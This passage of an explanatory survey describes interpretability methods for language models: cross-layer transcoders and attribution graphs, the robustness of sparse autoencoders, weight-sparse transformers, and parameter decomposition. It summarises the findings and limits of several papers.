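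A chain of ordinary transcoders can be hard to follow because a concept that persists through ten layers may appear as ten features, each activating the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer 5's MLP, for example, is the sum of what features in layers 1 to 5 write there. Training minimizes the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. Unlike the basic SAE's penalty, this one levels off as a feature gets stronger, so it comes closer to counting the active features.

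Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest transcoder for the small model replaced all of its MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy predictions by using only prompts where the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. Even so, a replacement that makes a different prediction on half of these prompts can't serve as an explanation of the model.

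### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and make three changes to the replacement:

1. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.
2. They fix each attention head's weights at the values they had in the original run. This is known as freezing attention.
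3. They also fix the numbers by which the model divides its activations in its rescaling steps.

The corrected replacement now produces exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. The error terms would produce this match however bad the transcoder was, so the match isn't evidence that the replacement works the same way as the model.

The changes make it possible to calculate one feature's effect on another by multiplication and addition. Suppose a feature has strength 2 and writes in the direction (1, 0.5), and a later feature reads in the direction (3, −2). The dot product is 3×1 − 2×0.5 = 2, so the first feature contributes 2×2 = 4 to the second. If all other contributions add up to −0.5, the total is 3.5, and the second feature is active if this total exceeds its threshold.

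An attribution graph maps these contributions. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so an algorithm removes the less important nodes and connections. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by only 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, and researchers then group similar features by hand.

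### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It could have produced this answer in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital, or it could have memorized a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

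The graph contained both a two-step route and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group of features that promote the names of capitals, and this group and the Texas features together activated features that promote "Austin".

To check the graph, the researchers changed activations in the original model. They inhibited a group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal strength, which pushes harder than simply removing it:

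| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, the group for capitals hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit the "capital" features | The group for capitals weakens, and the Texas features hardly change |
| Inhibit the group for capitals | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Inhibit the Texas features and activate the California features from a prompt about Oakland | The model answers "Sacramento" |

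The last result is the most convincing, because replacing the Texas features with California ones wouldn't have produced the capital of California if the model had only memorized a link from Dallas to Austin. Similar swaps worked for other places, though the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly when the place wasn't a US state.

The same method showed, less expectedly, that the model had prepared possible rhymes before writing a line of poetry. Lindsey and colleagues asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Inhibiting them and activating a feature for "green" changed the last word, but only if the researchers did this at the line break. Such planning is hard to establish from the model's output alone. Lindsey and colleagues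 found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

### How often the method works

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs revealed only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They call their examples existence proofs because they show that a mechanism operates in the cases studied but can't guarantee that it does elsewhere.

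One reason for the failures is that nobody can interpret the error terms. Another is that attention is frozen, so a graph shows what information attention heads move between tokens but not why the heads attend where they do.

In one example, the 18-layer model had to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", given the first letter, N. In the graph, "DAG" traces back to the last three words, while "National" has almost no role. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly influences where the model attends.

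This is a serious omission for circuits like the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2, in which S-inhibition heads change where the name mover heads attend. An attribution graph for the same sentence could trace "Mary" from the prompt to the output, but it would take the name movers' attention to "Mary" as given, and that attention is most of what needs explaining.

The intervention experiments are also limited as a test of the graph. Researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects up to that layer must match the graph, and only effects in later layers can differ from it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put the most trust in changes to the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues describe the results across many prompts as generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

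A graph also explains only one prompt. To explain the model in general, one would read the weights between features without reference to a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found that these weights are often harder to interpret, because many connect features that never affect each other in practice. The method did work for the addition of small numbers.

### A test on a mechanism already known

Researchers rarely have a known mechanism to compare a graph with. One exception is a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues found MLP neurons that raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes an attempt to find the same mechanism with a cross-layer transcoder. The replacement model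 matched GPT-2's next-token prediction 59% of the time.

The researchers built a graph for the sentence about 1711, picked out the most influential features and measured which years each one promoted for about a hundred different starting years. These are some of the features they examined:

| Feature | Ending years it promotes | Starting years for which it does so |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Mostly those above 60 | All, with little difference between them |
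| 461858 | About 10 to 30 | 6 to 14 |
| 349410 | Around 11 | 11 only |
| 402486 | Low numbers, which is often wrong | Below 27 |
| 399423 | Even numbers | Odd numbers |

The agreement was partial. Several features promote later years, as Hanna and colleagues' neurons do, and the method found them without the laborious experiments behind the original result. But the strongest feature hardly depends on the starting year, and promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790. Other features work only for a narrow range of years and look more like entries in a lookup table than parts of a general comparison.

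The feature for even numbers is also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", which the original study had not found. The feature may therefore represent opposites in general.

The Goodfire researchers found another discrepancy, which they couldn't explain. In ordinary text, feature 425104 was most active just before the largest year in a passage, which suggests that it compares years, but its measured effect on the output didn't depend on the starting year. They had chosen all the features from a single prompt, and they suggest that combining several prompts might have given a cleaner circuit. The result gives more reassurance about finding relevant parts than about recovering the algorithm.

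### Further uses in 2026

Anyone can now build such graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library, if transcoders are available for the model. But Barez and colleagues could list only a few other uses of cross-layer transcoders, including the one by Goodfire and a 2026 analysis by Harrasse and colleagues of how models represent several languages. This is probably because the transcoders take a lot of computing to train and the graphs are hard to use. Training the transcoder for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model took about 3,800 hours on an H100, a specialized AI chip.

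Other researchers are trying to avoid the weaknesses of replacement networks. Wu and Barez (2026) adapted an existing method to find a circuit for a single prompt in the original model, without a transcoder. Barez and colleagues also describe an attempt to train a language model together with its SAE so that the dictionary's directions stay nearly perpendicular. This makes it more likely that each set of activations can be described in only one way using the dictionary. Because this training changes the model, researchers can't use it to explain a model that already exists.

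### Searching for inputs that change the explanation

In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff studied how much an explanation changes when somebody rewords a sentence. They tested SAEs and transcoders for five open models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters. For each sentence, they picked a word with many meanings and changed the text before it in three ways: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word with a synonym, or having a language model rephrase the whole sentence.

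They recorded the model's activations at the chosen word in each wording and drew the smallest box that contained them all. Then they searched the whole box, not just the recorded activations, for the point that changed the 20 most active features the most. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features in both the original and the new top 20 by the number in either. If 10 of the 20 stay the same, the two lists contain 30 different features, and the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33.

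These are the averages across layers for the smallest and largest changes:

| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.42 |
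| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Ladner and Althoff emphasize drops of 73% and 95%, but these come from the worst layer of the GPT-2 SAE, which was the worst case. An overlap of 0.05 there means that only about two of the 20 features remained.

The box also makes the results look worse than rewording alone would. Suppose two wordings give the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). The smallest box around them also contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), which neither wording produced. GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, so the box contains a vast number of such combinations, and the search can pick the most damaging one. The overlap for the reworded sentences is probably higher.

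The same applies to the paper's most striking example, a request about how to culture a laboratory sample. Every biological feature dropped out of the eight most active features at a point the search had found, but that point may not correspond to any actual sentence. Replacing "someone" with "somebody" in the request may therefore not have this effect, although it appears to. If it did, it could mislead a safety check that relies on those features.

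### Certifying the gap

The features could also change because the model changes, so Ladner and Althoff separately measured how far the replacement network departs from the model. For an SAE, this is the largest difference between any activation and its reconstruction anywhere in the box. For a transcoder, it is the largest difference between any of the MLP's outputs and the transcoder's prediction.

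A search for bad points gives a lower limit on this gap, and an automated verifier proves an upper limit. For the SAE in layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median lower limit was 0.055 and the median upper limit was 0.225 when one word was replaced with a synonym. When the whole sentence was rephrased, they were 0.187 and 1.935.

In every model Ladner and Althoff tested, the gap grew in later layers. Its lower and upper limits both grew, so the verifier's caution isn't the only reason. They conclude that the SAEs and transcoders in GPT-2's later layers are arguably too unfaithful to interpret meaningfully. Hadad and colleagues certified circuits in image classifiers, whereas these guarantees cover parts of language models, though only one layer at a time. Verifying a whole model would require each layer's possible outputs to fit inside the next layer's box. For the SAE in layer 6 of GPT-2, the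 current boxes are about five times too small.

They then retrained the layer 6 SAE with an added penalty on how widely its errors could vary across the box. This reduced the proven gap by about 90%. The SAE also became sparser, with its average number of active features falling from 74 to 14.

The relative improvement is large, but the guarantee is still loose. After retraining, the median proven gap was still about 50, although each activation in the typical box varies by at most about 0.7 in either direction from the centre. Accuracy on ordinary inputs also got worse. In a separate test with boxes where activations varied by only 0.01, retraining increased the median proven gap from 11 to 30.

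Retraining did little to stabilize the explanation itself. The verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they would stay the same throughout the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2, whose own next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym. They argue that a faithful replacement for a fragile model should be fragile too. This is a fair caveat, and it means the overlap figures alone don't measure how unfaithful a replacement network is.

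### An explanation longer than the model

Researchers can use one replacement network to study many different behaviours. With one transcoder, Anthropic's researchers could study geography, poetry and arithmetic in a commercial model. Every earlier method required a separate investigation for each behaviour, usually in a far smaller network.

Circuit tracing is much less exact than the analysis of modular addition. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 neurons in their modular-addition network with formulas, and the network's loss hardly changed. But half of the predictions of Ameisen and colleagues' small model changed on the test prompts when they replaced its MLPs with a transcoder, and they could restore the match only by adding back the part they couldn't explain.

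The explanations aren't compact either. Goodfire's transcoder for GPT-2 small has 49,152 features in each of 12 layers and about 3.4 billion parameters in total, more than 25 times as many as the model itself. ARC's matching sampling principle calls for explanations not much longer than the network's parameters.

The exchange is useful for generating hypotheses, such as that a model plans its rhymes, because researchers can test them on the original model, but it is a poor basis for claims about what a model will never do. Ladner and Althoff point out that even a faithful replacement network may be incomplete. If its dictionary is too small, it may have no feature for something dangerous that the model represents, and nobody reading the features would notice.

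## Training language models with few connections

A transcoder is easier to read than the model it imitates, but its predictions differ from the model's, and nobody can interpret the difference. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid this problem by training language models that are easier to read in the first place. They forced nearly all of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Researchers can then follow the model's own weights instead of those of an imitation.

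An ordinary model can spread a concept over many neurons without penalty, because every neuron can take input from thousands of places. When connections are scarce, training favors keeping each concept in as few places as possible.

### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, most of them with 8 layers. They learned from Python code that OpenAI's GPT-4 models had written, part of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Each training step has two parts:

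1. The usual procedure updates every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the training program keeps the weights furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a matrix may keep two of its four weights, which are currently 0.90, 0.02, 0 and 0. If the update changes them to 0.90, 0.01, 0.03 and 0, the program keeps 0.90 and 0.03. The model can therefore continue to change which connections it uses.

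Training starts with all the weights and usually reaches the target level of sparsity halfway through. The sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000. The researchers also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point. They left one table dense. It lists how likely each token is to follow the current one. People can easily interpret it, and without it the model would use up scarce weights on memorizing common pairs of tokens.

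### Isolating a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task is to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to end a string of text. Another is to choose between ".add" and "+=" after a variable, which depends on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performs it. These circuits have much smaller parts than Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2, which consists of whole attention heads. A node is a single neuron, a place where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream, or a single entry in a head's query, key or value. An edge is one nonzero weight.

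The pruning procedure gives each node an on-off switch and keeps the weights fixed. It trains the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. Gradient descent can't train a switch directly, because a tiny change to its setting usually has no effect, so the procedure calculates the gradient as if the switch were a smooth curve. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, which means the right answer typically gets a probability of about 86%.

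Pruning fixes each switched-off node at its average over all the training data. This is stricter than Wang and colleagues' test, which used averages over similar sentences, because an average over all kinds of code gives very little information about any one task.

Gao and colleagues also found it stricter than swapping activations between paired prompts. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. A swap would leave it unchanged, so researchers could miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

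### Closing a string

Python lets a string start with either kind of quotation mark but requires the same kind at the end. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron as its key. Its query at the final token is always about the same, so the head attends to the opening mark.
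3. The head uses the second neuron as its value. It copies this value to the final token, where it raises the logit of the matching mark.

To check that the query carries no information, the researchers held it constant across all the training data. This raised the model's loss about 18% as much as setting the query to zero did.

The two neurons, the query-key pair and the value have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could have found this circuit by following the weights, without knowing the task in advance. That would matter a great deal for a complete account of a model, because nobody can list all its behaviours beforehand. But some of the nodes also respond to other things in the training data, so this account explains only their role in this task.

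### Counting brackets by averaging

A second task is to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" that the model works as follows:

1. The embedding marks each opening bracket.
2. A head in layer 2 attends about equally to every token, so it computes the average of these marks over the text so far. More opening brackets give a higher average.
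3. A head in layer 4 acts as a threshold. If the average is high enough, it raises the logit of the double bracket.

This method should fail on long lists, because the average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of opening brackets. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the model closes two brackets when the average is above 0.15. In a text of 10 tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model answers correctly. If the text with two brackets grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one.

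The researchers found this failure in the full, unpruned model. The errors also varied with the strength of the activation that represents the average. The circuit implied a second weakness, which the researchers confirmed. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before an ordinary list, the model closed the list with two brackets.

Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This is one of the better predictions from a circuit in a language model, because few people would guess from the task alone that longer lists are harder to close. The dense models may not contain the same circuit, though, since other methods could also get worse with length.

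The researchers simplified the pruned circuit before publishing it, removing some parts that seemed redundant and rescaling two activations to compensate. They warn that this can hide superposition, though they think it is harmless here. The main parts of this circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network and the omitted parts have another 1,217, so tracing the circuit without knowing the task would probably be difficult.

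Gao and colleagues interpreted one more circuit, which tracks whether a variable named "current" holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token where the program assigns its value. When the name appears again, another head finds that token by matching the name and copies the type. Induction heads use essentially the same two-step method.

### Smaller circuits and expensive models

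On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same training loss. Fixing a circuit's nodes at their average values while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance. The circuits are therefore both sufficient and necessary for their tasks, at least by this kind of test.

With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models have a better trade-off. If the total number of weights grows while the number of nonzero weights stays the same, the predictions improve and the circuits get smaller. One reason is that a larger matrix has more places to put the nonzero weights.

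This result is less encouraging because the models need so much computing. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, which a sparse model's scattered nonzero weights don't form. On an H100, the circuitry for multiplying these blocks does about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

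They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a limit that Barez and colleagues still listed in November 2026. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes models of about 416 million weights that predict steps in computer-checked proofs. In the sparsest of these, 90% of the weights are zero, which leaves about 42 million nonzero weights.

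Another limit is that the researchers designed all 20 tasks to be simple. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took one researcher about a day. For more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

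### Do the circuits match the model?

Pruning searches for any small set of nodes that gives the right answers, and it may find one that the full model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this on two-layer models trained on short stories. Sparse models did usually have smaller circuits than a dense one, though on one of three tasks the advantage was smaller and one of the three sparse models had none. The circuits also looked interpretable. But Drori found four signs that they differ from what the models compute:

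- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which "when" must follow a sentence about a girl and "is" a sentence about a boy. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10.
- In one circuit, a head attended equally to every token. In the full model, the same head attended strongly to the name.
- Some nodes changed their meaning. One detected questions in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.
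- Many circuits gave wrong answers on new sentences that the full model handled well.

The last test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun must match the first name. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it must have been using the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on the same-gender sentences.

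A reader of Drori's post suggested an explanation. Switching off a node introduces an error, and with enough nodes to choose from, a search can find a set whose errors cancel to give the right answer. The reader proposed letting an adversary choose which omitted nodes to switch off, so that the circuit has to work for any choice.

These results are evidence against the pruning method, but Drori says they have little bearing on whether training sparse models is a good idea. They may also apply less to OpenAI's circuits. Drori set omitted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, and thinks using averages might have made the circuits more faithful, although the one for "he" and "she" would then have needed about 100 nodes. The evidence is strongest for the bracket circuit, because it correctly predicted new mistakes by the full model.

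However, Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. In early experiments, even the part of causal scrubbing that deals with omitted nodes was much harder to pass than the test with averages.

### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters, across all the text a model handles. They did not use tasks or circuits.

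The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote 100 candidate rules as short computer programs, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". To score a rule, the researchers measured the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies (L₁), then only where it doesn't (L₂). L is the loss with the weight intact everywhere, and L₀ is the loss with it set to zero everywhere.

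recovery = 1 − (L₁ − L) / (L₀ − L)

inverse = 1 − (L₂ − L) / (L₀ − L)

The score is the lower of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. Restoring it only where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.0001, a recovery of 0.9. Restoring it only everywhere else brings the loss down to 2.0008, an inverse of 0.2. The score is 0.8, because 1 minus 0.2 is lower than 0.9.

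A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. A random rule that applies to half of them would score about 0.5. Because a rule might fit the passages it came from by luck, the researchers tested it again on ten fresh samples of text. The last column counts only weights whose average score on those samples was reliably high:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably |
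|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model of general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These figures cover only nonzero weights in the MLP layers. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss passed. The pass rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the four models always ranked in the same order.

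Some rules for individual weights were more detailed than a description of the whole neuron would be. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and each of its nine input weights has its own rule, including rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. The scores also depended on which tokens the rules could use. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, which isn't enough to tell whether a string is still open. The score rose to 0.83 when rules could also use the previous eight tokens.

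Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that, counting the zeros, the great majority of weights in these sparse models have explanations. This is true but generous, since about 98% or 99% of the weights are zero by design. Most of the weights that do something failed the strict test, though some might pass if the rules could be written in a richer language. The researchers also acknowledge that a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight computes. Even if every weight had such a rule, researchers would still have to work out how the weights combine.

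### Reaching models that already exist

The models people use are dense, so Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse models to dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model. Before each attention and MLP layer, a "bridge" translates activations between the two models in both directions. The training objective is for a calculation to start in one model and finish in the other with almost the same output as the dense model.

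In one test, the prompt contained a string that began with a double quotation mark. The researchers set the sparse model's activation for quote type to the value it has for a single quotation mark, then applied a translated version of this change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to end the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These two edits in a four-layer model are early evidence that some features of the sparse and dense models correspond, but they don't establish that the sparse circuit describes how the dense model does the task.

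In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from the dense model's weights instead. They approximate each weight matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can then switch units off and look for circuits in the usual way.

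They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. Errors built up across the layers, and the loss was 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but it used 2.9 billion tokens of text, compared with 20.6 million for the decomposition. The method also worked on single matrices from Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters.

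This takes far less compute, but the result is far less sparse. It has about a third as many weights as the original matrices, compared with one in 1,000 in OpenAI's sparsest models. Because of the further training, researchers are also again studying a modified copy of GPT-2. Yan and colleagues warn against assuming that each unit is independent or has a single meaning.

A third approach leaves the weights dense and limits which tokens each attention head can link. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) took existing models, gave every head a gate between each pair of tokens, and trained the models to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near its original value. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44% of its links between tokens, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits in the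 modified models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections than in the originals.

This could help with one of the main gaps in circuit tracing, because researchers can identify which heads carry information from one feature to another when there are so few links. However, it does not simplify the MLPs.

### Does a specially built model count?

In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls special training a downside that his team accepts because it makes the circuits so clean. The team hopes to build a series of readable models, up to the level of GPT-3, and use them to learn what kinds of circuit to look for in frontier models.

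That plan depends on sparse and dense models having similar circuits. The evidence so far is mostly that they behave similarly, which is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. They tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting weights, and both kinds fail on long lists. Training a model to be sparse also strongly discourages superposition, which may be what makes dense models hard to understand.

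Specially built models have a clearer use as a standard for testing other methods. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer model of children's stories with ordinary weights but sparse activations. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and only the 8 most active can contribute at any token. A language model given descriptions of these neurons predicted where they would be active with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% by chance.

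Each MLP's output in the model is a sum of eight known directions, so the researchers could check whether replacement networks find them. This check isn't possible in an ordinary language model. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a transcoder's directions scored 0.71 on average and a sparse autoencoder's scored 0.47.

The harder problem for safety is whether these results extend to behaviour that people worry about. Replying to Gao's announcement, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the work could scale to things such as a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow subject such as deception. This would take less compute but would not explain the whole model.

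Fully understanding a sparse model would still be an important result, even if it didn't help explain any other model. It would show that a network can learn to predict ordinary text or code by methods that people can follow from beginning to end, which nobody has yet established. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

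## Splitting a trained model's weights into simple parts

Weight-sparse training produces readable circuits only in models built for the purpose. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights of an existing model into simple parts, only a few of which matter for any one input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies the newest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The core team works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

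### Why weights and not activations

A transcoder can compute things that the MLP it imitates can't, so it may learn a different method that gives similar outputs. Parts of the weights don't have this problem, because any combination of them is a possible setting of the model's own weights. Bushnaq and colleagues also want to make precise edits to a model and predict how it will behave on unfamiliar text, both of which are hard when the explanation describes a different network.

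The method assumes that a network uses only part of its weights on any given input. Removing the weights that store the capital of France, for example, shouldn't change the output for a prompt about the colour of the sky.

Each part is a rank-one matrix, uvᵀ. It takes the dot product of the input vector with a read direction, v, and adds that multiple of a write direction, u, to the output. In the earlier example of three features stored in two dimensions, the weight matrix splits naturally into three such parts, each of which reads one feature and writes that feature's arrow. Standard ways of factoring a matrix give at most two parts here, because the matrix has only two rows. VPD allows more parts than a matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate computations that are in superposition.

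### Four requirements

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of parts plus a remainder, Δ:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Training adjusts the parts to meet four requirements:

| Requirement | How training enforces it |
|---|---|
| The parts add up to the original weights | The remainder makes the sum exact, and a penalty on its size keeps it small |
| Few parts matter at any one token | A penalty on the parts' importance scores |
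| Removing the other parts, in any combination, doesn't change the output | Two penalties on changes to the output, one for random removals and one for the most harmful removals a search can find |
| Each part is simple | Every part has rank one, and a further penalty discourages parts that matter at many tokens |

The importance scores come from a second network, which trains alongside the parts and gives each one a score g between 0 and 1 at every token. Training multiplies each part by some number between g and 1, so a part with a score of 1 stays unchanged and a part with a score of 0 may stay, shrink or disappear. The remainder always has a score of 0. The output should match the original model's whatever the multipliers are.

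Rank one doesn't guarantee simplicity, because a single rank-one matrix can sometimes do two unrelated jobs on different inputs. The last penalty discourages this by being higher for one part that does both jobs than for two parts that do one each. If a part has a score of 1 at n tokens in a batch, its penalty is proportional to n × log₂(1 + n). If each job occurs at three tokens, the penalty is proportional to 6 × log₂ 7, or about 16.8, for the single part and 2 × 3 × log₂ 4 = 12 for the two separate parts combined.

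### Why every combination matters

Suppose that at some token part A adds 1 to a logit and part B subtracts 1:

| Parts removed | Change in the logit |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Both | 0 |
| A only | −1 |
| B only | +1 |

If a test removed all the supposedly unimportant parts at once, A and B could both count as unimportant. The explanation would then omit two real effects that cancel each other. Under VPD's rule, both parts have to count as important.

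A lookup table with no connection to how the model works would also pass the weaker test. Someone could invent a separate part for every training example, choose its weights to reproduce the model's output on that example, and mark it as unimportant on all others. They could then add one more part to make all the parts add up to the original weights. The lookup table fails the stricter test because switching on the parts for other examples disrupts the output.

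The stricter rule should also let researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the model's output on one sentence and another set explains its output on a second, the two sets together should still explain both outputs. Researchers could then build up an explanation of the whole model from explanations of its outputs on single sentences.

Nobody can try every combination of multipliers, and random ones miss the worst cases. With 100 pairs like A and B acting on the same logit, random multipliers typically change it by about 4, but removing every A and keeping every B changes it by 100. VPD therefore uses gradients to search for the multipliers that change the model's output the most, which is the adversarial part of the method.

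### Toy models with known answers

The researchers developed the method on networks small enough to work out what the parts should be. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each APD part took as much memory as the whole network. The researchers also had to choose in advance a fixed number of parts to keep for each input, and the results were very sensitive to that choice.

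Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced rank-one parts, learned importance scores and random removal in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. One of their test networks stores five features in two dimensions, so the right answer is five parts. They allowed 20, and training shrank all but five to almost nothing. The five pointed in the right directions and had about 99% of the right length, compared with about 90% under APD. They then inserted a two-by-two matrix that leaves its input unchanged. The new method correctly found two more parts, while APD failed.

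Another test exposed a mistake in the earlier work. In a toy network whose 50 neurons compute 100 functions, APD had split the output weights into 100 parts, one for each function. The new method found 50 parts that the network always uses together, and so act as a single mechanism. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey had not been sure beforehand which answer was right, and concluded that APD erred because of a badly chosen number of parts.

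In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended the method to a two-layer transformer trained to do induction and recovered both steps of the mechanism. One part was enough for every matrix they decomposed except the second layer's value matrix. That matrix had 11 parts, probably because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

Christensen and Smith also tried the method on GPT-2 small, but only on two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. Suppressing two parts linked to Bryant's name made "basketball" much less likely. With so little text, most of the model is unused, and training can use those unused parts to build a new mechanism instead of describing the existing one. They added an extra loss to discourage this.

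### Ten thousand parts

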